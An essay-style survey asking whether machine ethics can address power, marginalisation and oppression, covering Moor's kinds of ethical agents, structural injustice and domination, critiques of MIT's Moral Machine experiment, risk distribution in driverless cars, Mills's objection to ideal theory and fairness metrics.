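# Can machine ethics address power, marginalisation and oppression?

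## What machine ethics is, and what its critics mean by power and oppression

Machine ethics is the research field that tries to enable machines to make or follow moral judgements. It took shape in the early 2000s, when philosophers and computer scientists began to ask whether a driverless train or a care robot could take moral considerations into account. A machine designed to do so is called an artificial moral agent. Early projects were small programs for narrow areas such as medical ethics, while more recent ones train language models on large collections of human moral judgements. Critics object that the field treats morality as a series of separate choices, each with a right answer, and so overlooks history, domination and the harms that social structures cause.

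The meaning of "machine ethics" varies slightly between writers. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, use "machine ethics" and "artificial morality" as two names for building moral decision-making into computers and robots. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, calls the engineering work artificial morality and uses "machine ethics" for the philosophical study of it. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, includes both the engineering and the philosophy in machine ethics, along with the question of whether anyone should want such machines.

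The wider ethics of AI concerns how people should build and use these systems. In the introduction to their collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use machines, in which those people are responsible for preventing misuse. For a robot that reminds an elderly woman to take her pills, the ethics of AI covers whether a care home should buy it and who pays when it fails. Machine ethics covers how often the robot should repeat the reminder before it becomes a nuisance, and whether it should tell her daughter that she refused, because the robot has to make these decisions itself, on the spot.

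Some philosophers doubt that machine ethics has a coherent subject. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the weak versions credit a machine with "having an ethics" by a standard that would normally be too low, since the machine need not reflect or even act, while the strong versions may not describe any machine that currently exists.

### Kinds of moral machine, and ways of building them

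The philosopher James Moor divided up the range between those extremes. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with the *ethical impact agent*, any machine whose operation does good or harm, intended or not. His examples are a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children for the work. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations, usually safety, built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and an aircraft's warning system sounds when the ground is too close. Designers can build in vices too, as in Misselhorn's example of a slot machine designed to keep people paying.

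An *explicit ethical agent* identifies moral information and uses it to work out what to do, including when principles conflict. The usual comparison is with a chess program, which represents the position, lists the legal moves and calculates the best one. Moor illustrated the type with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) described a modest real example, a system that abstracted a principle from examples of correct moral judgements within a limited domain and then used it to guide its own behaviour. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human. Moor thought full agency too high a target and implicit agency too low, so he recommended that the field aim for explicit agents.

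Systems that learn from data don't fit neatly into this scheme. A neural network trained to be ethical learns to tell cases apart but contains no principle that anyone wrote down, and Anderson and Anderson record the view that it falls in a grey area between implicit and explicit. Another division may be more useful for questions of power. The machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose scheme Misselhorn sets out, grade machines separately by autonomy and by ethical sensitivity. An autopilot has much autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics, has little autonomy but much ethical sensitivity. A program that advises a loan officer and one that refuses loans could run on identical moral principles, but only the second imposes its decision on an applicant with no human decision in between.

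Builders have three broad methods. A *top-down approach* puts moral principles or rules into the software and derives verdicts from them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of such systems, notes that this approach assumes people already know enough about ethics and only need to translate it for the machine. The translation is hard because principles tend to be vague, they conflict, and a rule to weigh consequences doesn't limit how many the machine must count. On Moor's reading, Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, would oblige robots to search the world for harm to prevent.

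A *bottom-up approach* learns moral verdicts from examples of human judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million annotations. Such systems handle messy particular cases better, but it is difficult to predict their behaviour or reconstruct the reasons for it. For that reason, Misselhorn recommended in 2022 that they be confined to strictly controlled laboratory conditions, but language models have since come into wide use outside the laboratory.

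*Hybrid approaches* combine the two. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes one for a scheme that matches patients with kidney donors. Its designers asked members of the public which features of a case they considered morally relevant. The resulting list serves as a minimal theory, which the designers hoped would be less arbitrary than a moral theory they chose themselves.

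All of these methods take their morality from people. Bottom-up learning, as the survey describes it, requires "enough correctly labeled data", so somebody has to decide which labels are correct. Somebody also has to choose the principles or the members of the public. These choices raise political questions before the machine judges anything.

### The field's case for itself

The argument for building such machines starts from the observation that machines already act in situations with moral stakes. Allen and colleagues describe how Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and did not use a particular credit card until he had nearly reached the Pacific. When he tried to buy fuel with it, the company's computer flagged the purchase and blocked the card, because he was almost 2,000 miles from home and had not used the card along the way. He telephoned, and a human agent listened to his story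 and removed the flag. A tank of fuel matters little, but Allen and colleagues also ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

The argument continues that people cannot supervise every such decision. Hundreds of engineers in separate teams, and often separate companies, contribute to a modern system, so perhaps no one can foresee how it will respond to new inputs. Anderson and Anderson also point out that people who micromanage an autonomous machine lose the benefit of its autonomy. They describe a demonstration video of a robot that does little more than give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show the empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video shows that the woman knows. Even this simple device raises questions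 of paternalism and privacy.

Misselhorn accepts the founders' reasoning but makes it conditional. *If* people want autonomous machines in a given area, they will need artificial moral agents there, but whether they should want such machines remains open. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, two critics whose replies Stenseke summarises, go further. They observe that a heart monitor is used in life-and-death situations but doesn't need to be able to reflect on right and wrong. It should report to the doctors, who make the moral decisions. This is a good answer for machines that report, but a weaker one for the credit-card system, which acted without reporting to anyone first. The founders' case is strongest where an institution has already handed the decision to a machine, and it offers little help in judging whether the institution should have done so.

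### Structural injustice, oppression and domination

The critics take their vocabulary from political philosophy. A case invented by the philosopher Iris Marion Young, and retold by Himmelreich and Lim in *AI and Structural Injustice*, shows why they use it. Sandy, a single mother, faces eviction because a developer has bought her building. She cannot afford most flats near her work, so she settles on one forty-five minutes away and spends her savings on a car for the commute. The new landlord then wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children may become homeless. Everyone she dealt with may have been decent to her. Her old landlord, for example, perhaps sold only because he could not afford to maintain the building properly.

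Young calls this structural injustice, meaning unjust disadvantage that many ordinary actions and rules produce together, often without a single wrongdoer. The structure includes laws, lending rules, habits, stereotypes and physical things such as where the roads and cheap flats are. Even when there is no wrongdoer, someone may have been able to change the outcome. The philosopher Maeve McKeown、revised Young's account, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies her revision to AI testing. McKeown classes homelessness as an *avoidable* structural injustice, one that powerful agents could end but do not. She separates this from deliberate structural injustice, which powerful agents keep going for their own gain. She holds that both kinds give the powerful a moral responsibility to act.

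Young uses "oppression" to mean systematic social constraint on a group's ability to develop and express itself. Constraints like Sandy's are oppressive when they regularly fall on a group, such as single mothers or Black tenants, and limit what its members can make of their lives, rather than being one woman's bad luck. Marginalisation, one form of oppression, is the exclusion of a group from useful participation in social life.

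Domination is a different complaint, because it concerns what somebody *could* do. Social power is the power people have in their relations with one another, including control over the conditions in which others act. Philip Pettit gives the leading modern account of when such power becomes domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interference in a person's choice as removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person in a choice when it has the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will, whether or not it ever uses that power. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out on politics but lets her speak at election time, so that she speaks by the employer's permission.

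Suppose, similarly, that Sandy's old landlord could have ended her tenancy whenever he liked but was too kind to do it. If she kept quiet about the damp to stay on good terms with him, his power shaped her life even though he never used it, and a complete record of his actions would show nothing wrong.

Two details of Pettit's account bear on machines. When he calls dominating power "arbitrary", he means that it is unchecked, which is a matter of fact, not that its holder uses it unfairly. He also considers domination clearly objectionable only when it reaches the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as moving house or associating with others. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

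Philosophers disagree about whether only agents can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) reports that Pettit and Frank Lovett require an agent, either an individual or a group able to act together, while Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan hold that laws, norms and customs can themselves dominate. On Pettit's view, the housing market does not dominate Sandy, though it may leave her no option but to rent from a landlord who dominates her.

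### Three objections

If a system that rates actions as right or wrong assessed each act in Sandy's story separately, it would find selling a building, asking for rent in advance and buying a car all acceptable. Each verdict is defensible, but none of them reveals the injustice. Critics draw at least three conclusions from failures of this sort, and often don't distinguish between them.

The most ambitious objection, the *representation objection*, is that computation cannot represent oppression at all. Himmelreich and Lim raise this possibility without endorsing it. They ask whether knowledge of structural injustice might be impossible to quantify or formalise, and whether people in certain social positions have better access to it than others. Only an argument in principle could establish the objection, since a good system could still follow any number of bad ones. Terry Horgan and Mark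 Timmons make a related argument in moral philosophy, that no set of exceptionless general principles could capture the whole of morality. But they allow that principles could capture part of it, and Misselhorn replies that a working artificial moral agent needs no more than that.

People who make a *performance objection* accept that a machine could take account of oppression but claim that existing ones do not, or do it badly. This is an empirical claim, and the best-known such evidence comes from outside machine ethics. American hospitals used an algorithm to pick patients with complex needs for extra care. It predicted medical spending accurately and without a significant racial difference, and its designers used spending to measure need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. According to Himmelreich and Lim, researchers found in 2019 that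 the percentage of Black patients receiving the extra help was 17.7, when it should have been above 46.

That algorithm's failure shows how an unjust structure can enter a system through a reasonable-looking choice of what to measure. In Moor's terms the algorithm was only an ethical impact agent, so the failure does not show that a system built for moral judgement would fail in the same way. The case also somewhat weakens the representation objection, because the researchers detected the injustice statistically and a better measure of need would reduce it.

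A machine that judged Sandy's case perfectly would answer both of these complaints but not a third, the *control objection*, which says that automating moral judgement in itself shifts power, however good the verdicts are. Moor, who supports machine ethics, suggested the basic idea when he argued that even if a robot might be competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, she would still be justified in preferring to decide for herself. Pettit's theory strengthens the objection. He holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and by the same reasoning good verdicts would not end domination either.

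Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, however, use the theory to argue that rule by algorithm could *reduce* domination, an argument Hamilton (2025) examines in *Digital Domination*. They say that an algorithm has no will to impose, and that it removes the discretion of officials whose decisions vary with mood and hunger. Pettit's definition gives them some support, because it requires a dominator to be aware of its power. But a company that can rewrite the algorithm as it pleases has both will and awareness, and Sparks and Jayaram accept that automated rule must not simply pass on the will of its makers. In their example, a bank that lends by algorithm must let customers challenge its decisions.

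The control objection is therefore largely about contestation, the ability of affected people to challenge a judgement and get it changed. Colin Allen could do this when his card was blocked. He rang a number and a person unblocked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse and delivery workers who typically cannot contest an algorithmic manager's decision to cut their paid hours or dismiss them.

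## How the moral case is described: the Moral Machine and the single forced choice

A machine that judges a case works from a description, and whoever writes the description decides which facts it can consider. The best-known descriptions in machine ethics come from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016 to learn how people thought driverless cars should behave in crashes that would kill someone whatever the car did.

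The format goes back to the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. The Moral Machine replaced the trolley with a car that cannot stop, and gave the potential victims different ages, jobs and body sizes.

### What the experiment asked and found

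Each visitor saw two pictures of the same crash. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and each time one group of characters died and another survived. In one example from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing the road against the signal. The car kills them if it stays on course, and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy, if it swerves. Visitors clicked on the outcome they judged preferable, and could not choose to toss a coin or treat both groups alike.

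Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the software drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and "large" people, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more lives and fewer. Every dilemma also randomly varied three other factors, for a total of nine: which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether a group was inside the car or in the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

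To separate the factors, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes people's choices on average, across variations in the other factors. They expressed each effect as a difference between two probabilities. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so in a direct choice between the two, respondents would spare the young roughly 75 times in 100. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were similarly strong. Respondents also showed weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, and criminals ranked below dogs in the comparison of individual characters.

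Across 98 countries, the more unequal incomes were within a country, the more strongly its respondents favoured high-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that daily encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may shape both those preferences and how much inequality a country tolerates. On either explanation, the data partly record existing hierarchies, and a car that followed these preferences would apply those hierarchies to decisions about who dies.

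The researchers did not recommend such a car. They said that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive, because the participants had selected themselves and probably resembled the internet-connected, tech-savvy public. They also admitted that the scenarios unrealistically gave the car perfect knowledge of who everyone was and who would die. But they argued that public preferences should inform policy. In 2017 a German ethics commission had proposed prohibiting any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that governments which gave children no special status would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children.

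### An algorithm as a policy

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that the experiment guaranteed wrong answers. Jaques first criticises its categories. A "criminal" might be a mass murderer or somebody once convicted of using marijuana, and a doctor might be an abuser. No car could tell these people apart by looking at them, and moral equality should rule out trying anyway. Respondents chose by label because the pictures gave them little else to go on, so the design drew out the prejudice that the researchers then recorded.

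Better categories would fix that problem, but Jaques's main argument would still apply to a version of the Moral Machine with no doctors or criminals, because it concerns the step from one choice to a rule. As she puts it, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A human driver who swerves makes one choice, but a manufacturer that programs the swerve makes the same choice for every car it sells, so it needs to ask what pattern of advantage and disadvantage the rule will create. Jaques draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that a series of transactions can have disastrous cumulative effects even when each one is fair by local standards, a pattern that also appears in Young's story of Sandy.

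Suppose that in each of 1,000 crashes, a car must kill either an older or a younger person, and that 70% of survey respondents would spare the younger. A manufacturer could turn that result into a rule in several ways, and the choice of method can greatly change the outcome.

| Rule for the car | Older people killed | Younger people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the majority | 1,000 | 0 |
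| Match the vote shares, sparing the younger with a probability of 70% | about 700 | about 300 |
| Toss a coin | about 500 | about 500 |

1,000 people die under every rule. Under the first, 70% of respondents support each decision taken alone, yet all the people who die are older, and the views of the other 30% have no effect. Someone who judges one crash at a time never sees these totals, and some of the 70% might reject the first rule if they did. The example counts against describing moral cases one by one. Because the totals are easy to compute, it does not support the representation objection, which holds that computation cannot capture group disadvantage at all.

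Jaques illustrates the pattern with a supermarket car park. If every car swerves away from children and towards the elderly, children can dart about safely while older people are almost certain to be run over, so older people lose access to public places. The example exaggerates the danger, since a car moving at walking pace can nearly always stop. If forced choices are very rare, an age rule would hardly keep anyone from the shops. The burden would then be smaller, but older people would still carry all of it.

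A better defence of the age rule is that everyone who grows old was young first, so over a whole life each person is protected when young and at greater risk when old, which is not true of a rule about gender or wealth. This defence has some force for people born after such cars arrive, but today's pensioners would get only the greater risk, because no car offered the protection when they were young. Jaques's point that older people have a right to go to the grocery like anyone else also concerns what they can do now, whatever advantages they had when young.

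Her other cases concern how people would respond to a rule. If cars always swerve onto the pavement to avoid someone in the road, the road becomes the safer place to walk. If cars protect only pedestrians who are crossing legally, the policy amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking, in places such as Manhattan where people who wait for a legal chance may never get across. A rule about legality would also do the most harm in neighbourhoods with few crossings. Jaques would therefore have planners add crossings, guardrails and clear lines of sight, and would consider leaving the remaining cases to chance. Respondents to the Moral Machine could not propose any of this, because the scenario began after the brakes had failed.

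A death in 2018 supports her view that the important choices come earlier. A self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the street. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), the system apparently kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "person" or "other object", and the software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The car was not weighing her life against anyone else's, but its developers had decided which pedestrians it should expect, perhaps without realising that this was a moral decision.

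Machine learning gives a technical reason for the same conclusion. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to fill half the training data with unavoidable crashes, so that the car will handle them correctly. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. If the second programmer is right, the best available car may occasionally hit five people where it could have hit one, and will still save more lives overall. A verdict on a trolley case therefore doesn't translate directly into an instruction for a car, even if it is correct and everyone accepts the principle behind it.

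### Whether people want cars to treat lives unequally

Jaques's argument leaves open what the respondents themselves would say about a policy. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* by adding an answer that the Moral Machine had left out. They recruited samples in the United States and Britain that roughly matched the national populations, and kept 2,352 people after attention checks. They asked about one feature at a time. About half the participants had to say which of two groups a car should kill, and the rest could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally.

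The people who had to choose gave much the same answers as visitors to the Moral Machine, which suggests that the differences in sample and method mattered little. Adding equal treatment as an option changed the answers. When forced to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. But when the number of victims differed, most people still wanted the car to save more lives.

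Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, to check whether participants had liked the equality option only because its wording didn't mention killing. The new wording said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but on lawfulness 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Participants chose the first car 89.9% of the time.

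Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between Black and white victims, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

The Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published alongside the criticism. They object that the first study's wording was loaded. The two unequal options were worded as killing children or killing elderly people, while the third was worded only as treating lives equally. They say the third option could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They point out that the milder wording in the second study had already reduced the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They add that visitors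 who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and that if millions had done so, the analysis would have found no preference about age.

Awad and colleagues then report previously unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors; the age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and no wording encouraged people to choose it. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was equality for gender and fitness, but not for age or lawfulness, where people leaned towards the young and the law-abiding. People who had favoured high-status characters in the pictured dilemmas chose equal treatment of social status when they could set the rule directly. Awad and colleagues conclude that the pictures may have exposed an implicit bias that the same people would not want cars to act on.

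The slider data may be biased towards the original result, because each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, calculated from the choices they had just made. Anyone who left it roughly where it was would seem to confirm that result. The team ran a separate analysis of only the sliders that people had moved, which helps, although a starting position can influence even someone who moves away from it. The evidence on age therefore conflicts, and the public's view seems to depend on how researchers ask. The evidence on status is more consistent. The sliders started from choices that favoured the rich and people still moved them to the middle, while critics using another method and another sample found the same preference for equality. This makes the finding that troubled readers most, that the public wants cars to spare executives before homeless people, the least well supported.

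This weakens one defence of crowd-sourced machine ethics, that it at least gives people what they want. A person can prefer one outcome when forced to choose between two, yet reject a rule that would produce that outcome every time. A designer who infers a policy from such choices is therefore attributing to the public a view that many people would reject.

### Dilemmas as a test of machine morality

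The original experiment described people's opinions, but researchers soon used the data for other purposes. Three members of the team helped propose a voting system that would use the data to automate moral decisions. Others treated agreement with the respondents as a benchmark, which in machine learning means a dataset with a score for how well a system performs on it. If most respondents would spare the larger group, a car that does so gets a higher score, and the developer may call it more ethical.

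LaCroix calls this a category mistake. Philosophers use trolley cases to explain moral intuitions, not to decide what to do about trolleys. Foot's subject was abortion, and she chose trolleys partly because readers have few settled feelings about them. Comparing a case in which sacrificing a person seems permissible with one in which it seems wrong helps readers find the difference that explains their reactions. The conclusion is only that *if* someone has these intuitions, a certain principle explains them. Anyone who scores a machine against the intuitions takes them as given. The score measures how closely the machine matches a particular group of people on average, but developers present it as a measure of how ethical the machine is.

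*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) states the same fault more simply, as a step from what people say they would do to what a machine ought to do. Hubert Etienne, as summarised by Rigley in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022), adds that visitors to the website were reacting at first sight and not reasoning, and that adding up millions of uninformed reactions produces no reasoned knowledge. People settle moral questions by debating them, and visitors to the website had nobody to debate with.

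LaCroix grants that there may be no moral facts for a benchmark to measure, in which case social acceptability is the best standard available. LaCroix's objection is that researchers who measure acceptability often believe, and tell others, that they are measuring something else. Bigman and Gray's results further weaken the case for acceptability, because on social status the single verdicts the public accepts differ from the general rule it accepts. Even someone who equates ethics with acceptability needs to know which of the two the public must accept.

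LaCroix's claim that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design is perhaps too sweeping. It holds for the original trolley case, but a choice between an executive and a homeless person is hardly a dilemma in this sense, because a car that regularly favoured the executive would clearly be wrong. A tester could therefore still check for discrimination by swapping the two people's occupations, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the verdict changed. This test doesn't need a survey to supply the correct answer, and it would catch discrimination that a car might learn from survey data.

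Etienne goes further and opposes letting cars make ethical decisions at all. He argues that machines are not moral agents, so the chain of responsibility breaks when they decide. Rigley finds Etienne's later arguments less convincing than his attack on the survey. Those arguments also face a practical difficulty, because a driverless car distributes danger among the people around it whenever it moves.

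### Risk in ordinary driving

The best defence of the trolley cases starts from that fact. Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the Moral Machine, told the magazine Prospect that critics who call such crashes extremely rare miss the point, because the trolley problem is an abstract way of representing trade-offs. A car's position in its lane, or how aggressively it overtakes, can shift danger between cyclists, passengers and pedestrians. The effect is tiny on a single journey, but over millions of journeys it will determine who dies.

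Rahwan is right that the trade-offs are real, so machine ethics has not invented the problem. But this does less to justify how the Moral Machine describes them. If the moral choice is about where a car drives in its lane, repeated a million times, then it is a policy in Jaques's sense, and a picture of one crash with certain deaths leaves out both the probabilities and the repetition. Basl and Behrends point out that a survey could include probabilities, and some research has moved in this direction. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a study in which people set the distances between a driverless car and the vehicles on either side of it. They kept the car in the middle when both vehicles carried the same number of people, and otherwise moved it closer to the vehicle with fewer people.

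A policy of counting only the number of lives at stake would regularly steer cars towards cyclists, who nearly always travel alone, and away from full cars, whose steel bodies protect the people inside. The policy seems humane, and it agrees with the preference for saving more lives that Bigman and Gray also found, but leaving age and status out of the description does not guarantee that risk is distributed fairly.

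Engineers have begun to work directly on how risk is distributed. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) presented path-planning software that aims to distribute risk fairly among road users and follows the recommendations of a European Commission expert group. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the software estimates every risk from the car's point of view. The two parties to a possible collision often face different risks. A crash that dents the car may kill a cyclist, and a car may correctly estimate that passing through another driver's blind spot is safe when that driver doesn't know it is.

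The researchers define risk as the expected severity of a collision and compare three planners. An "egoistic" planner minimises the risk to the car, an "altruistic" one minimises the risk to everybody else, and a "collective" one minimises the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenes at junctions, merging lanes and motorways, the collective planner put 7.5 to 8.7% more risk on the car than the egoistic one did, and 8.4 to 22.3% less on other road users. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. The other vehicles in the simulations never reacted to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict it. Still, the planners show that a machine can represent a moral trade-off as a distribution of risk across many people, without a judgement about who deserves to die.

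Somebody must still choose between the planners, and what is safer for the people inside the car may be more dangerous for the people outside it. Earlier surveys by Rahwan, also described in Prospect, found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but wouldn't ride in one and opposed rules to make them compulsory. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* notes that buyers may prefer a car that always puts its passenger first. If manufacturers follow their customers, people who can afford the cars will be safer and people who walk or cycle will be less safe, though no respondent will have voted for that result.

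Regulators have started to assess driving as a whole. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to test vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and keep monitoring it after release. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles on which the British government consulted until September 2026. They would require driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

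These rules come much closer than a forced choice to treating the algorithm as a policy. Whether they protect disadvantaged groups depends on how officials measure safety, because a vehicle could be safer than human drivers on average yet more dangerous to people in wheelchairs. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* describes another British consultation, which stresses that the safety of automated vehicles must not disadvantage vulnerable road users. To check that, officials would need separate casualty figures for each group.

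## What formal principles can and cannot say about domination

Even a full description of a case doesn't settle what to do about it, so a top-down system applies explicit principles to reach a verdict. This approach is attractive partly because outsiders can read the principles and work out which facts about power affect the verdict and which don't.

### How a top-down system scores an action

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide the process into three stages. The machine starts with a list of options, a context and a list of factors that might matter. In moral evaluation, it picks out the morally relevant factors and rates each option on them. In moral assessment, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible, for instance by requiring a minimum score. In moral decision, it chooses among the permissible options. If there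 are none, it falls back on something else, such as asking a person.

Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a social media post containing "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. The calculation uses three factors: the picture shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. Removing the post rates well on the first factor, neutrally on the second and badly on the third. Leaving it up rates badly on the first and well on the other two. Which options are permissible depends on the rule for combining these ratings. If an option needs at least two good ratings, the post stays up. If a single bad rating rules an option out, neither option is permissible.

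The choice of factors matters as much as the rule. The longer list of possible factors includes the fact that the photograph shows a living person, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, but the calculation does not count this as relevant. If this factor counted in favour of removing the post and against leaving it up, each option would have two good ratings and the first rule would permit both. The calculation is only an illustration, but it excludes her interests before applying any rule.

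### Mills's objection to ideal theory

The philosopher Charles Mills argued that moral theorists systematically make omissions of this kind. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005, later reprinted in *Black Rights White Wrongs*), he criticised ideal theory, meaning moral theory that starts from an imagined just society rather than from existing injustice.

Mills explains the problem with a comparison from physics. A physicist can treat a smooth, Teflon-coated surface in a vacuum as frictionless because the idealised model is nearly true of it. The same model would be absurd for a surface covered in Velcro, and anyone who wanted to make that surface smoother would first have to study what made it rough. Mills thinks actual societies are like the Velcro surface, since most of humanity has lived under some form of oppression.

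He lists six typical features of ideal theory. It treats people as equal, separate individuals, without the relations of domination that place some above others. It assumes they have unrealistic abilities. It contains little about oppression, past or present, and it assumes that families, economies and legal systems work as they should. It leaves out how oppression distorts what people believe about their own society. Some versions also assume that everyone does what justice requires.

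Such assumptions can lead designers to underestimate harm. Suppose a benefits office's software must decide whether to suspend a woman's payments because a database suggests that she has undeclared income. If the designers assume that the database is accurate, that officials follow the rules and that she can easily correct a mistake by telephone, they will see little harm in suspending the payments first and investigating afterwards. But if the database is full of errors and nobody answers the telephone, she may lose her home as a result of the suspension.

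These arguments are compatible with abstraction. Mills points out that "patriarchy" and "white supremacy" are highly abstract concepts that describe how societies work without idealising them. He also rejects the view that oppressed groups should give up general principles, because they need such principles to claim that they are objectively oppressed and to settle conflicts between different groups' claims. His remedy is better concepts. For years, men's magazines regularly ran cartoons of bosses chasing secretaries round a desk, until the concept of sexual harassment led people to see the behaviour as a wrong. Before then, no programmer could have put sexual harassment on a list of relevant factors. The example counts against any list that its designers regard as final, but it gives little support to the representation objection, because someone can add the concept to the list once it exists.

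The main defence of ideal theory comes from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* shaped most later work on the subject. Rawls agreed that actual injustices are the "pressing and urgent matters", but thought that only ideal theory could provide a systematic grasp of them. Mills replies that Rawls had thirty years to move on to those matters and never did. This is a fair complaint about Rawls and his followers, though it doesn't prove that they started in the wrong place. Mills also says ideal theory is popular because most philosophers are well-off white men, whose lives come closest to the ideal. Their background may explain what they overlooked, but it doesn't show that their principles are false.

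Another defence is that a model makes no claim about the actual world until somebody applies it. This may excuse a philosophy book, but a machine in use applies its model to every case it handles. *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* describes a continuum from strongly ideal to strongly nonideal theory. Asking whether a whole system counts as ideal theory is therefore less useful than asking which assumptions it makes and whether they are true where people use it.

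Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, makes a related criticism of researchers who take principles for AI from Rawls. Rawls's difference principle permits economic inequality only if it benefits the worst off, defined as those with the least income or wealth, but some researchers have applied it to race and gender. Silva's larger point is that Rawls's principles are meant for a society's basic institutions and can't be used to judge a single biased decision. They support ending a particular form of discrimination only if doing so moves society closer to the ideal. Silva prefers Young's theory, which covers structural power and the discussions in which oppressed groups learn to name what is happening to them. In Rawls's defence, his principles include fair equality of opportunity, so a society in which employers routinely rejected women would hardly count as just. But Rawls did not set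 out to provide a principle for judging individual job applications, which a program that sorts them needs.

### Fairness metrics as small-scale ideal theory

Many programmers have tried to fill that gap with fairness metrics, formulas that measure how far a system's decisions depart from some form of equality between groups. A common one, demographic parity, requires a system to approve the same proportion of each group. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that this work repeats the method of ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a fair world, choose a formula for the distance from it, and adjust the algorithm to reduce that distance.

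Such a formula can miss serious wrongs. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the details of any case. A parity metric shows no disparity because the judge treats all groups alike, but the judge wrongs each defendant by denying them their right to a proper hearing, regardless of how the others are treated.

Most of these metrics are also anonymous, meaning that swapping the groups leaves the score unchanged. Fazelpour and Lipton accept anonymity in measures of income inequality but not in judgements about discrimination, because the cause of a gap matters as well as its size. In American universities, demographic parity fails both between white and East Asian students and between white and Black students. East Asian students are well represented despite a history of discrimination, while Black students are under-represented because of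 such a history. Under a metric that records only the gaps, both cases would call for the same correction.

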